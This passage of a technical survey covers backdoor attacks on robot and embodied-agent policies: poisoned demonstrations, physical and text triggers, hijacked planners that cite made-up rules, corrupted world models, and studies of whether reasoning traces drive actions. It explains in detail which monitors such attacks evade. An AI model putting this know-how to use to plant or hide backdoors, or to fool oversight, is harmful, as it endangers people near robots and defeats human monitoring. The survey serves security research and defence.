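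*SilentDrift* spreads the error across steps instead. Many VLAs express each action as a change from the current position, so small errors add up unseen within an action chunk. For example, an extra millimetre per step moves the hand eight millimetres off course over an eight-step chunk. A check on single actions may miss this, so a monitor has to track where the hand ends up.

### A different goal

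GoBA replaces the robot's goal without degrading how well it moves. Zhou and colleagues sorted triggered runs into three levels, depending on whether the arm touches nothing, tries and fails to carry out the attacker's goal, or succeeds. The table counts only the runs that succeed.

The attack success rate depends on the model's skill as well as on the backdoor. In a separate test on LIBERO-Object, the trigger was a knife, which is hard to pick up. OpenVLA completed the planted goal in 25.6% of runs, but in another 59.0% it reached for the knife and failed. The backdoor had therefore activated in about 85% of runs, more than three times the attack success rate.

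Zhou and colleagues also varied how much of the task they replaced, using a packet of cookies as the trigger. The arm succeeded in 62.3% of runs when it had to take the cookies to a new place, 60.1% when it had to put them in the usual basket, and 49.3% when it had to pick up the correct item and put it in the wrong place. This last attack is the weakest, but it would give a monitor the least warning because the arm does what the user asked until it is already carrying the object.

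OpenVLA generates an action as a series of tokens, as a language model generates text. π0 starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a smooth movement, a method called flow matching. In *FlowHijack*, An, Luo and colleagues argue that backdoor attacks designed for token-based models can't be applied directly to models like π0, and their own attack targets the refinement process. But GoBA's poisoned demonstrations worked better on π0 than on OpenVLA, which suggests that this limit doesn't apply to poisoned demonstrations.

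A monitor that checks only for jerky or aimless movement would miss this kind of attack, because the arm moves smoothly toward a clear goal and the only fault is that the goal doesn't match the instruction.

### A sequence chosen by the attacker

Li and colleagues found that most existing attacks either made the robot fail or left it frozen, so they added their own attack, BackdoorVLA, to the *AttackVLA* benchmark. Its trigger combines an object in the scene, such as a popcorn container, with the phrase "\*magic\*" in the instruction. They poisoned 4% of the demonstrations to plant a complete action sequence from the benchmark's data, and an attack counts as successful only if the arm reproduces that sequence.

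Averaged over the three models, the attack succeeded in 81.5% of triggered trials on LIBERO-Object but only 28.1% on LIBERO-Long. Limited skill explains part of the difference. SpatialVLA completed 19% of the Long tasks without a trigger, so its 21% on the planted sequences is close to its usual rate on long tasks. But OpenVLA completed 76.6% of the Long tasks without the trigger and only 19.2% of the planted sequences with it, which limited skill doesn't explain. Li and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples were too few to cover such varied tasks. Raising the poisoning rate to 10% increased OpenVLA's attack success to 49.4%, which supports that explanation.

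In tests on a physical Franka arm running π0-fast, the planted action sequences were to throw fried chicken in the bin and to put it on a plate. The attack succeeded in 50% of trials on average.

The phrase alone gave an average attack success of 66.7%, the object alone 46.2%, and both together 58.4%, so adding the object to the phrase didn't help. In DropVLA, by contrast, the word was the weaker trigger, but it failed only when 1.25% or less of the data was poisoned, and at 5% it always worked. These results suggest that a trigger phrase can work as well as an object but needs more poisoned examples.

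An attacker can also design a backdoor that certain instructions suppress. Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, planted such backdoors in SmolVLA and made them require a combination of conditions to activate. The attacks succeeded 63% to 71% of the time, and performance on clean tasks was perfect. An investigator who guesses the trigger and shows it to the robot might still see normal behaviour if the instruction used in the test suppresses the backdoor.

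### Planners that adopt the attacker's plan

A planner chooses steps such as "pick up the knife" and leaves the detailed movement to other software. BALD, an attack framework by Jiao and colleagues, targets planners that receive a written description of the scene. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, LLaMA-2 and PaLM 2 for driving and household tasks, and planted behaviours that included accelerating towards an obstacle and putting a knife on a bed.

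BALD has three kinds of trigger:

- A rare phrase in the planner's prompt. The attacker needs access to the running system to insert it.
- A situation in the world, such as a grey trash bin at the roadside. The attacker only has to arrange the scene.
- Words hidden in a database that the planner consults. They reach the planner when it looks up advice for a similar scene.

The attacks that used a phrase or the database succeeded nearly 100% of the time. The situation trigger succeeded more than 65% and up to 90% of the time. It is harder to plant because similar scenes can set it off by accident. Jiao and colleagues therefore included training scenes that differ slightly from the trigger and lead to a normal decision.

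*BEAT* moves the trigger from text into images. Its agents look at a simulated home and choose one step at a time, using the user's instruction, the current image and a record of past actions and feedback. If $\hat{t}$ is the first step at which the trigger object is visible, the attacker wants the policy at step $t$ to be

$$\pi^{bd}_t = \begin{cases} \pi^{cl} & \text{before step } \hat{t}, \\ \pi^{tar} & \text{from step } \hat{t} \text{ onwards,} \end{cases}$$

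where $\pi^{cl}$ does the user's task and $\pi^{tar}$ follows the attacker's plan. The switch is permanent. The agent keeps following the attacker's plan when the object is out of view, and the record of its past actions gives it the information to do so. In one simulator, OmniGibson, the trigger is a knife and the plan is to put it on the sofa. In the other, ALFRED, the trigger is a vase and the plan is to drop it on the floor. Successful attacks took nine steps on average.

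A trigger object such as a knife looks different from every angle, and agents trained on data with attack examples mixed in often switched to the attacker's behavior when no trigger was present. *BEAT* adds a second stage of training on pairs of examples with the same history, one with the object in view and one without, and rewards the model for telling them apart. In the table, attack success is the share of triggered scenarios that end as the attacker intended.

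| Model and simulator | Clean success, harmless fine-tuning | Clean success, BEAT | Attack success, BEAT | False activation, one stage | False activation, BEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B, OmniGibson | 17% | 18% | 77.9% | 7.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B, ALFRED | 32% | 34% | 59.2% | 22.5% | 0% |
| InternVL3 8B, OmniGibson | 19% | 23% | 74.1% | 50.0% | 0% |
| InternVL3 8B, ALFRED | 24% | 26% | 80.8% | 81.3% | 0% |

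The backdoored agents were much better at the attacker's task than at their users' tasks, partly because the attacker's task is always the same. Each rate comes from 100 scenarios, so the small gains in clean success are weak evidence that the second stage improves ordinary performance, and a measured false activation rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

*BEAT* also measures whether the agent switches at the right moment, using an F1 score (1 is perfect) that penalises both missed and false activations. The full method scored 0.92 and 0.95 in OmniGibson but 0.72 and 0.87 in ALFRED. In OmniGibson, the agent's images include labelled boxes around the relevant objects, which makes the knife easier to recognise. ALFRED's images have no such boxes, and most failed attacks there happened because the agent didn't react to a small or half-hidden vase.

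GPT-4o was harder to backdoor. Standard fine-tuning through OpenAI's service gave an attack success rate of zero. Extra training focused on the moment when the model switches to the backdoor behavior raised the rate to 32.4% in OmniGibson and 55.8% in ALFRED. The service did not support the second stage with images, so the false activation rates stayed at 10.0% and 19.5%.

### What a triggered planner writes

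The poisoned training examples in BALD contain chains of thought that use the trigger as a reason for the harmful decision. In the trash-bin attack, the reasoning includes a made-up traffic rule, the "law of gray-trash-bin-in-front". Jiao and colleagues had a language model rewrite normal reasoning so that it led to the harmful action without openly malicious wording. They also used different reasoning formats for triggered scenes and near misses, which helped the model distinguish them.

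Triggered BEAT agents write something similar: "I see a knife in the environment, which satisfies the KNIFE law." The training responses almost certainly included reasoning, because this phrase is too specific for the model to have produced without training on similar text. The paper's formal description of the training data, however, lists only instructions, histories, images and actions. *BEAT* measures false activation by counting trigger-free runs in which the agent writes its backdoor reasoning.

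A trace monitor therefore has a good chance of catching both attacks, because the agent openly cites a rule that doesn't exist. A monitor that checks only for harmful intentions could still miss them, since a sentence about a trash-bin law sounds harmless.

*Watch Out for Your Agents!* (Yang, Bi and colleagues, 2024), a study of software agents, distinguishes attacks that change the agent's final output from attacks that change only its intermediate thoughts and steps and leave the output correct. For example, a backdoored agent might always use the attacker's preferred translation tool but still return a good translation. The paper also distinguishes triggers in the user's request from triggers that the agent comes across while working, which were harder to plant. With 50 poisoned examples, a trigger that the agent came across while working succeeded 78% of the time.

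BALD and BEAT change both the reasoning and the final action. An attack that changed only the intermediate steps would be more serious on a robot than in software, because those steps are physical. A robot could deliver the right cup to the right table but carry it over someone's laptop on the way. An attack that changed the action but left the reasoning the same would defeat a trace monitor. Neither BALD nor BEAT attempts this. BALD's false reasoning helps its backdoor activate reliably, so an attacker who left it out would need another way to make activation reliable.

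### Corrupting what the agent predicts

Some agents plan with a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen after each possible action. A separate decision module uses these predictions to choose an action. In *TrojanWorld*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) put the backdoor in the world model and leave the decision module untouched. The attacker trains the world model and publishes it for others to use.

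Let $h$ be the agent's history of observations and actions, and $a^\dagger$ the attacker's target action. The complete agent should satisfy

$$a(h) \approx \begin{cases} a_{\text{clean}}(h), & \text{if the trigger has never appeared} \\ a^\dagger, & \text{if the trigger is in view or has just left it.} \end{cases}$$

Training is meant to change the world model's output in triggered scenes so that the unchanged decision module picks $a^\dagger$. It is also meant to keep decisions in ordinary scenes the same and to extend the effect to the steps after the trigger disappears.

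Huang and colleagues tested three agents on simulated control tasks. The trigger was a magenta sphere that appeared halfway through a run and stayed for about 16% of the run. They measured the distance between the agent's action and a target action, an arbitrary setting of 0.5 on every control, where zero is an exact match. On the DeepMind Control tasks, an unpoisoned DreamerV3 agent scored 0.957 while the sphere was in view and 0.961 afterwards. The backdoored agent scored 0.030 and 0.138, and its return without the trigger was slightly higher than the unpoisoned agent's. Each condition had only ten episodes. Because the target was arbitrary, the results show that the backdoor can steer the agent's actions, but not that the agent pursued a goal.

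The trigger's effect didn't always last. TD-MPC2, which compares possible plans before each action, scored 0.217 on the same tasks with the sphere in view but 0.866 once the sphere was gone, almost the same as the unpoisoned agent's 0.880. Huang and colleagues link this recovery to TD-MPC2's limited memory of the trigger. DreamerV3 carries information from one step to the next, so the trigger can keep affecting it after it disappears from view.

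Huang and colleagues describe the attack as steering the agent's imagination, which fits TD-MPC2 better than DreamerV3. TD-MPC2 scores imagined futures as it runs, and the backdoor gives the highest scores to plans that begin with the target action. DreamerV3 uses imagined futures mainly in training. When it runs, its decision module acts on the world model's estimate of the current situation, which the backdoor corrupts. In both cases the decision module responds correctly to false information. A check comparing TD-MPC2's chosen plan with its next action would find no mismatch, because the corruption happens before the agent chooses the plan.

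## Triggers in the physical world

Most of the triggers so far have been patterns added to an image or objects placed in a simulator. To set off a backdoor in a real building, an attacker has to place an object or cause an event there, and has little control over how the robot's sensors register it.

### What changes outside a simulator

A moving robot sees an object from many angles and distances, in changing light, and often with something in the way. Distance matters a lot because many policies work from small images. One TurtleBot policy discussed below receives 84-by-84-pixel images. A trigger that fills a 16-by-16 pixel block from half a metre away fills only a 4-by-4 block from two metres.

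*Beyond the Patch* (2026) tested adversarial objects, which mislead policies that nobody has tampered with. Printed cubes and cylinders with specially computed textures still worked in real rooms, although lighting, shadows and print quality made them slightly less effective. An attacker who plants a backdoor has an easier job, because the training data can show the trigger under many conditions.

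A trigger's placement can matter more than image quality. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) used seven ordinary items as triggers for face-recognition networks. Sunglasses and a bandana kept working after the team blurred the test photos, compressed them and added noise. Earrings worked 69% of the time in one network, but the rate rose to 99% when the team digitally moved them onto the face. The network relied on facial features and made little use of the edges of the picture.

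That rule does not apply directly to robots. In a study of factory arms, Zhang and colleagues put workshop objects at the edge of the overhead camera's view, away from the task. The attack succeeded in 36 of 40 runs across two real arms and two tasks.

### Accidental activation

For a trigger to work from any angle and in any light, the policy has to respond the same way to a wide range of images. The wider that range, the more likely it is to include images of harmless objects. The robot may then misbehave with no attacker nearby, which is dangerous for the people around it and may expose the backdoor.

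In *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024), a fake beard triggered a backdoor in a face-recognition model 98.7% of the time, while objects resembling the beard triggered it 50.8% of the time. An attacker can train a model to ignore specific look-alikes but can't anticipate them all.

A trigger can also be a spatial relation between ordinary objects. *CIS-BA* (2025) planted such triggers in object detectors and measured false activations in 0.47% to 3.92% of video frames that did not meet the trigger condition. In the video with the most unusual results, the false activations came when the objects nearly met that condition. Even the lowest rate is high for a robot, because at ten frames a second it would mean about three false activations a minute in similar scenes. An agent like *BEAT*'s never switches back to the user's task, so a single false activation would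 divert it permanently.

Ordinary performance tests can miss these events because a few wrong actions barely change the total score. Huang and colleagues therefore counted, in their work on world-model backdoors, how often the agent's action came close to the attacker's target when no trigger was present. In one simulated task, this happened in at most 0.05% of cases.

### Everyday objects as visual triggers

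In 2024, Wang, Pan and colleagues tested an attack called TrojanRobot on a small myCobot arm, and later expanded the work in *Robot Collapse* (2026). In the arm's software, a language model plans the steps and names the objects, a vision model finds those objects, and conventional code moves the arm. The attacker inserts an extra vision-language model between the planner and the vision model. When a CD is in view, this extra model changes the object names it passes on. One version swaps them, so an arm told to move the red chess piece to the black one would move the black piece to the red one. The planner's text stays correct, so a monitor that reads only that text would find nothing wrong.

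The extra model gave the attacker's answer for all 25 triggered photographs in a test set. On the real arm, the attack succeeded in 15 of 20 runs (75%). Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in lighting, angle and resolution between the arm's camera images and the training photos, and to errors by the other modules. The results by task suggest that these module errors matter a good deal. On two of the four tasks, the arm succeeded in every clean run and the attack succeeded in every triggered run. On the other two, the arm completed only 80% of the clean runs, and the attack succeeded in 60% and 40% of the triggered runs.

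He, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Everyday Object Meets Vision-and-Language Navigation Agent via Backdoor*, used a yoga ball, a wall painting and a door as triggers to stop an agent that follows written directions through a house. The agent stopped every time it encountered a trigger, even when the directions emphasised walking past the ball. On routes without a trigger, the version with the yoga-ball backdoor reached its destination 66.2% of the time, compared with 65.9% for an untampered agent. The researchers note that an owner could use the same method to keep a robot out of a bedroom.

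He and colleagues call this a test in "physical space", but they used no robot. The agent moved between fixed viewpoints in photographic scans of real houses. Only 12 of the 52 test routes for the yoga ball had instructions written by people, and ChatGPT reworded these to make the other 40. The perfect score is therefore stronger evidence that the attack works across varied wording than across varied viewpoints. In a further test, the team pasted the ball into 99 other routes, and the agent stopped in 97% of them. In another, changing the images' hue, brightness, contrast and saturation made no difference.

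### A printed patch and a second sensor

Many robots combine a camera with other sensors, which an attacker usually can't influence. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, studied this problem on a real TurtleBot3 that had to reach a goal without hitting anything. At each step its policy receives

$$o_t = (x_t, s_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the camera image and $s_t$ is a list of 36 distances from a *LiDAR*, a laser scanner that measures how far away the surroundings are. A patch on the floor changes the image to $\tilde{x}_t$ but leaves the distances alone. The backdoor therefore has to produce the target action from $(\tilde{x}_t, s_t)$ whatever the distances happen to be.

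A single fixed pattern can fail because the network combines both inputs before it chooses an action. As a simplified example, suppose the patch adds 2 to the network's score for turning right, and a wall close by on the right subtracts 3. The patch then works in an open corridor and fails beside the wall. (The TurtleBot in the Daze hardware tests avoided this problem because its policy used only a depth camera.)

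Huang, Ye and colleagues propose DGBA, an attack that trains the policy on many patterns instead of one. A *diffusion model*, a network that turns random noise into images, generates the patches. The attacker varies their size, angle and brightness and sometimes covers part of them. The attacker poisons 5% of training steps, chosen from those that most affect what the policy learns. All training takes place in simulation. For the real-world test, the team printed one of the generated patches and laid it on the robot's route.

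The table shows results on the real robot for policies trained with two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO. An attack counts as successful if the robot sees the patch and then carries out the chosen behaviour, which is turning left, turning right, driving straight ahead or stopping. BadRL is an earlier attack that also poisons only the most influential steps.

| Attack | Clean success, PPO | Attack success, PPO | Attack success, TRPO |
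|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | – | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% | 43.9% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% | 46.5% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% | 11.9% |
| DGBA | 89.1% | 83.5% | 76.3% |
| DGBA, one fixed patch | 86.0% | 43.4% | – |
| DGBA, no simulated camera variation | 88.5% | 56.7% | – |

With a single fixed patch, DGBA's success rate fell by almost half. Huang, Ye and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the changing LiDAR readings, but their experiment doesn't isolate that cause. The diffusion model also adjusts its patches to provoke the target action, so the generated patches may be more effective than the fixed one. A test with constant LiDAR readings would help separate the two explanations.

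SleeperNets, an older attack, works by editing rewards, which the attacker in this study can't do, so its 21.3% may understate what it could achieve with its usual access. The study gives no trial counts for its rates, so their margins of error are unknown. Still, a rate of 83.5% on a moving robot with two kinds of sensor is good evidence that a printed patch can work outside a simulator.

### A trigger underfoot

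A legged robot also senses the ground through its feet. *StepTrigger* uses this sensation as the trigger for a simulated Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot whose vision-language planner chooses where to walk next. After the robot crosses a patch of small stones or low spikes in the room, the backdoored planner chooses points that lead towards a blue cylinder, which stands in for a person.

The software compares recent readings from each leg with a running baseline for flat ground, because walking produces large, regular changes in force and a simple pressure threshold would not work. It passes a summary of any unusual contact to the planner. Bumping into a wall, starting abruptly or getting stuck can also register as unusual contact. The researchers recorded 1,311 such false alarms and 124 real crossings. They trained the planner on 800 of the false alarms, paired with harmless decisions, and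 on six copies of each real crossing, paired with the attacker's decision.

The main test was offline. The researchers gave the planner 240 recorded situations from the simulator and checked which destination it chose.

| Recorded situation | Correct decisions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal walking, planner should behave normally | 79 of 80 | 98.75% |
| False trigger, planner should behave normally | 74 of 80 | 92.50% |
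| True trigger, planner should approach the cylinder | 61 of 80 | 76.25% |

The planner clearly learned more than "unusual pressure means attack". But the three groups are the same size, which hides how common accidental activation could be. In the full set of recordings, false triggers outnumber true ones by more than ten to one. If the test rates held for that mixture, the planner would choose the attacker's target about 95 times after a true trigger and about 114 times without one. More than half of its attacks would be accidents. (The researchers collected false triggers on purpose, so a robot in ordinary use might meet fewer.)

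The paper argues that the 76.25% activation rate per query is conservative, because a robot crossing the patch queries the planner several times. If the queries were independent, three would give a 98.7% chance of at least one activation. But by the same reasoning, ten false triggers, each with a 7.5% chance of activating the backdoor, would have a 54% chance of activating it at least once.

In some full simulated runs, the robot turned towards the cylinder, but the researchers report no success rate because its path didn't always cross the patch. They have not yet tested the attack on a physical robot, where the patch would need careful design. In simulation, a sparse patch may not produce a clear signal, and a dense or tall one can make the robot fall.

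### Rare arrangements of ordinary things

Some triggers contain nothing unusual, whereas a CD on a workbench may look out of place. *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (Ashcraft and Karra, 2021) defines a trigger as *in-distribution* if the observations that contain it belong to $\Omega$, the set of all observations that the environment can produce. A grey square pasted into the corner of a game screen is not in-distribution, because the game never draws one.

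The main example is a grid world in which an agent has to reach a green square without stepping on lava. The lava appears in a different place each time, and the trigger is two lines of lava that form a cross or a T. The agent reached the green square in 97 of 100 runs without the trigger and walked into the lava in 94 of 100 runs with it.

Vyas and colleagues add that the arrangement should be extremely rare in normal use, so that it doesn't appear by accident, and that the attacker must be able to produce it on purpose.

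An *anomaly detector* on the input learns what normal observations look like and raises an alarm when a new one differs too much from them. It works poorly against these triggers because every part of the scene is normal and only the combination is rare, and a complex environment has many rare combinations. Suppose the trigger arrangement appears in one frame in 10,000, and so does each of 1,000 harmless arrangements. If no two appear together, a detector that flags anything as rare as the trigger will raise an alarm on 10% of ordinary frames.

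Vyas and colleagues showed this problem in a defence that cleans each image before it reaches the policy. The defence learns how normal frames vary and removes any other variation. In the game Breakout, it removed a white square from the corner of the screen but left a trigger made from a missing tile, because tiles disappear in normal play. The missing tile is a borderline case under Ashcraft and Karra's definition, because the game's rules would not allow a gap in that place. Vyas and colleagues therefore looked for triggers in the network's activations instead.

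In *FlowHijack*, An and colleagues applied the same idea to real scenes, using an open drawer, a cup without its lid and a person in a plaid shirt as triggers for a real robot arm running π0. They report that the arm consistently failed when the trigger was present. These triggers are easy to arrange and attract no attention, but they are also common, so the attacker runs a serious risk of accidental activation.

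### Which checks could reveal which trigger

A trigger can also be text or the robot's own pose. In *TrapVLA* (2026), text added to the instruction made a real ROKAE arm mistime its grip, or grasp and release objects in the wrong place, with no change to the camera images. Syeda and Elmahallawy used a phrase combined with the arm's starting pose as the trigger. Their demonstration on a physical arm used scripted movements instead of a poisoned policy, so it isn't evidence that the attack works on hardware.

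No study here compared all the checks in the table, so the entries are inferences from how each trigger works.

| Trigger | Camera inspection | Prompt filter | Trace monitor | Contact log | Result on real hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object or printed patch (TrojanRobot, DGBA, factory arms) | Yes, if it looks out of place | No | Only if the trace mentions it | No | Yes |
| Object in a house (navigation agent) | Yes, if it looks out of place | No | Only if the trace mentions it | No | No, scans of real houses |
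| Ordinary scene state (*FlowHijack*) | Visible but looks normal | No | Only if the trace mentions it | No | Yes |
| Arrangement of lava squares | Visible but looks normal | No | No trace to read | No | No, simulation |
| Phrase in the instruction (*TrapVLA*) | No | Yes | Only if the trace mentions it | No | Yes |
| Starting pose and phrase (Syeda and Elmahallawy) | Pose visible but looks normal | Phrase only | Only if the trace mentions it | No | No, scripted demonstration |
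| Foot contact (*StepTrigger*) | Stones may be visible | No, if it reads only the user's request | Only if the trace mentions it | Yes | No, simulation |

Automatic inspection of camera images can work when the trigger is outside the task area. Zhang and colleagues built a filter that finds suspicious regions outside that area and removes them from the image. In five triggered runs on the sorting task, the filter cut successful attacks to one, and the arm completed the task in all five, so one run counted as both a successful attack and a completed task. The filter would miss a trigger attached to the screw itself, because the filter doesn't change the task area.

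The contact log is the most direct evidence of the trigger in *StepTrigger*, and the planner's input includes a summary of it. A filter that checked the whole input, not only the user's request, would therefore have the relevant readings, but it would still have to distinguish a planted patch of stones from ordinary rough ground.

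## Whether the written reasoning drives the action

In a reasoning VLA, the observation (which here includes the camera images, the instruction and readings such as the robot's speed) can affect the action through the trace or directly. Suppose a car's camera shows a red light, the model writes "the light is red, so stop", and the car brakes. The sentence may have caused the braking. Or the network may have recognised the light and used that to produce both, in which case the car would have braked whatever the sentence said.

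A trace monitor is far more useful if the sentence caused the braking.

### A strict definition of faithful reasoning

Foutter and colleagues divide a driving model's trace into three steps: a description of the scene ($z_1$), a justification for the next manoeuvre ($z_2$) and the manoeuvre itself ($z_3$), such as "keep lane" or "turn right". An ordinary reasoning policy then has the form

$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = \pi(z_1 \mid o)\,\pi(z_2 \mid z_1, o)\,\pi(z_3 \mid z_1, z_2, o)\,\pi(a \mid z_1, z_2, z_3, o).$$

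Every step, and the action $a$, can draw on the observation $o$ as well as on the text so far. In a fully faithful policy, each step would depend only on the one before it:

$$p(z_1 \mid o)\,p(z_2 \mid z_1)\,p(z_3 \mid z_2)\,p(a \mid z_3).$$

Here $o$ appears only once, so whatever the action takes from the observation has to pass through the text.

Watching a policy doesn't reveal which form it has, so the definition relies on an intervention. Let $do(z_k = \tilde z)$ mean that someone overwrites step $k$ of the trace with different text $\tilde z$. A policy with $K$ steps is *mechanistically faithful* if, for every step and every replacement,

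$$\pi\big(a \mid o, z_{<k}, do(z_k = \tilde z)\big) = \sum_{z_{k+1}, \dots, z_K} \pi(a \mid z_K)\,\pi(z_{k+1}, \dots, z_K \mid \tilde z).$$

The right-hand side averages over the steps the policy writes after the replacement. It contains neither the observation nor the earlier steps, so if someone replaces "keep lane" with "turn right", the car has to turn right, even on a straight road.

A useful robot is unlikely to meet this definition exactly. "Turn right" doesn't specify how sharp the bend is, so a car that got no other information from its camera would choose from the same range of paths at every right turn. The practical question is how much of the action depends on the text, and which parts do.

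### Why consistent text is not enough

Overwriting traces is generally impractical as a training signal, so Foutter and colleagues also define *behavioural* faithfulness, which a judge can assess from finished traces. The judge checks whether the scene description fits the observation, whether the justification follows from the description, whether the manoeuvre follows from the justification, whether the planned path carries out the manoeuvre, and whether the path fits the justification. A trace is consistent only if it passes all five checks.

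They prove that a mechanistically faithful policy always produces consistent traces, assuming a judge who makes no mistakes. But consistency isn't sufficient for mechanistic faithfulness. A car can brake because of what the camera shows, write a sensible sentence that doesn't affect the braking, and still pass all five checks.

Even the proved direction depends on what "consistent" means. In the proof, a step counts as consistent if its content can be traced to the earlier step. The result can fail under the everyday meaning. For example, a policy that turned left whenever its text said "right" would base its turns entirely on the text, but any sensible judge would call it inconsistent.

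Foutter and colleagues tested whether better driving comes with better reasoning by comparing two versions of Alpamayo, a family of reasoning models for driving, on 200 samples. One version had been trained only on demonstrations, and the other had also been trained with reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two versions' reasoning traces differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version's planned path was closer to the expert's.

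Reinforcement learning improved steering most reliably when it also improved the reasoning. But steering often improved even when neither the old nor the new trace fitted the scene, or when the annotator preferred the old one. When the two traces were similar, speed control improved by similar amounts whether or not they fitted the scene. This suggests that much of the improvement did not come through the written reasoning. The evidence is weak because nobody overwrote a trace, and splitting 200 samples into several categories leaves few samples in some of them.

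The team then trained a critic called Pinocchio to answer the five questions, using labels from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators on 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the question, and Pinocchio reached a balanced accuracy of 87% on held-out labels. The team used Pinocchio's scores as an extra reward while training a driving model, then tested the model on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, a country absent from the training data. The model passed all five checks on 61.4% of its outputs, compared with 43.4% for a model trained only to match the expert's path and 57.5% for one trained to match an expert's reasoning. Its path error was about 4% larger than that of the path-only model.

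Two features of this experiment limit what it shows about whether the written reasoning drives the action. First, Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and graded the final models, so a blind spot in Gemini would affect both. Second, the reward can make the text and the path more consistent by changing either one. Changing the text to fit the path would help a monitor little, because a model that has learned to write a fitting explanation for whatever it does reveals less.

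Foutter and colleagues also edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. The model trained with Pinocchio produced suitable reasoning and a suitable path, correctly linked, in 7.6% of them, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. They call this a 1.6-fold improvement, but it is about five scenes against three. The model's path suited the hazard in 31.8% of scenes, while its reasoning did so in only 18.2%. In at least one scene in eight, the path suited a hazard that the reasoning had not properly addressed, which points to the direct route.

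### Overwriting a robot's reasoning

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) carried out the kind of intervention the strict definition requires. They used DeepThinkVLA, a robot-arm policy that writes a short trace before each chunk of ten actions. The trace lists the objects in view and describes the next movement.

Their edit replaces each object's name in a text with the name of another object and changes nothing else. For example, "turn on the stove" can become "turn on the cream cheese box". They applied the edit to the instruction, the trace, both or neither, and ran each of these four conditions 600 times on LIBERO-Goal, with 20 rollouts for each of ten tasks, repeated with three random seeds. A rollout counted as a success only if the arm completed the original task.

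| Instruction | Trace | Success rate | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The policy's own | 97.3% | – |
| Correct | The policy's own, with objects swapped | 76.5% | 20.8 |
| Wrong | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% | 85.8 |
| Wrong | Written from the correct instruction | 59.3% | 38.0 |

The central comparison is between the last two rows, in which the policy received the same wrong instruction and started from the same positions. In the last row, the researchers had the policy write a trace from the correct instruction and the current image, then inserted that trace before the policy chose its actions. The correct instruction could therefore affect the actions only through the inserted trace. Inserting the trace recovered 47.8 of the 85.8 lost points, with a 95% confidence interval of 31.7 to 63.8.

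Success rates rose on all ten tasks, which would have about a one in a thousand chance of happening if the trace made no difference. The gains varied widely. Success at turning on the stove rose from 3.3% to 90.0%, but success at putting a wine bottle on the rack rose only from zero to 10.0%, compared with 91.7% when both texts were correct.

Before running the last condition, Trinh and colleagues predicted that a correct trace would leave a gap of only 5 to 15 points. The actual gap was 38.0 points, so the trace matters a lot but doesn't determine the goal by itself. Some of the gap probably comes from the direct influence of the wrong instruction, and some may come from the conflict between two texts that name different objects.

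Inserting a trace may also have changed the policy's actions regardless of the trace's content, because the software accidentally doubled the markers around the trace when pasting it into a fresh input. When the researchers reinserted a policy's own unedited trace at one moment in one task, part of the next action changed by up to 0.024, about a quarter of that action's largest movement component. They didn't measure how this affects success over whole rollouts. The doubled markers can't explain why the arm went back to the correct goal, since they contain no information about the goal, but they could change the size of every effect that involves an inserted trace.

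A well-chosen wrong trace could probably do more damage than the 20.8-point loss measured, because the replacement names came from all four LIBERO suites and most referred to objects that weren't on the table. Trinh and colleagues examined five rollouts of the stove task. When the trace named a basket, a moka pot or milk, none of which was present, the arm turned on the stove anyway. In the two rollouts where the trace named the cream cheese, which was present, the arm went for the cream cheese and failed. Five rollouts of one task can only suggest that a wrong trace does more harm when it names an object that is present, but this is plausible because the arm can't reach for an absent object.

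A developer who makes a robot's actions depend on its written reasoning, so that people can correct the robot by editing the text, also makes it possible for an attacker with access to that text to misdirect the robot.

### When the image gives the task away

In an earlier round of tests, Trinh and colleagues had swapped object names in the trace on all four LIBERO suites. Success fell much more on Goal than on the others. (The 19.3 points here differ slightly from the 20.8 above because the team later had to rebuild its software.)

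| Suite | What distinguishes one task from another | Points lost with a wrong trace |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Only the instruction | 19.3 |
| Spatial | The instruction and the starting arrangement | 6.2 |
| Long | The instruction and, for eight of ten tasks, the scene | 4.7 |
| Object | The instruction and the scene | 3.2 |

The ten Goal tasks all take place in one scene with the same objects. An image of that scene doesn't show whether to open the drawer, turn on the stove or move the bowl, so the policy has to get the task from language. On Long, however, a policy can usually infer the task by recognising the scene.

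Trinh and colleagues give a slightly different explanation for the other two suites. Every Object task is to put something in the basket, and every Spatial task is to put a bowl on a plate, so the policy needs language only to pick out the object. But each Object task has its own scene, and each Spatial task has its own starting arrangement. A policy could learn to recognise these tasks from the image alone, and the *LIBERO-PRO* tests showed that policies do memorise LIBERO in this way.

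Four averages are too few to establish either explanation. The team planned a finer analysis across all 40 tasks but dropped it because their measure of how far the image determines the task hardly varied within most suites. Still, the pattern is a reason for caution about benchmarks, since a model can seem to make almost no use of its trace on one set of tasks and depend on it heavily on another.

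### When the trace and the instruction disagree

In *TRAP*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested three models besides DeepThinkVLA on traces that conflicted with the instruction. They had each model write its trace for one instruction, such as "pick apple", then replaced the instruction with another, such as "pick knife", before the model produced its action. They repeated this at every step of the rollout.

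GraspVLA carried out the task in its trace in 94.2% of trials, the same rate as in normal use, and never the one in the instruction. With the instruction hidden, it still succeeded in 92.6% of trials. This is probably because the trace already specifies the whole task. GraspVLA's instructions always ask it to pick something up, and its trace gives the coordinates of a box around the target object and a position for the gripper.

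The other two models showed no such preference. MolmoAct's trace includes a predicted path for the hand, and InstructVLA's is a written subtask. Both completed fewer tasks when trace and instruction disagreed. To see which one the robot leaned towards, Huang and colleagues compared its movement with a normal rollout of each task:

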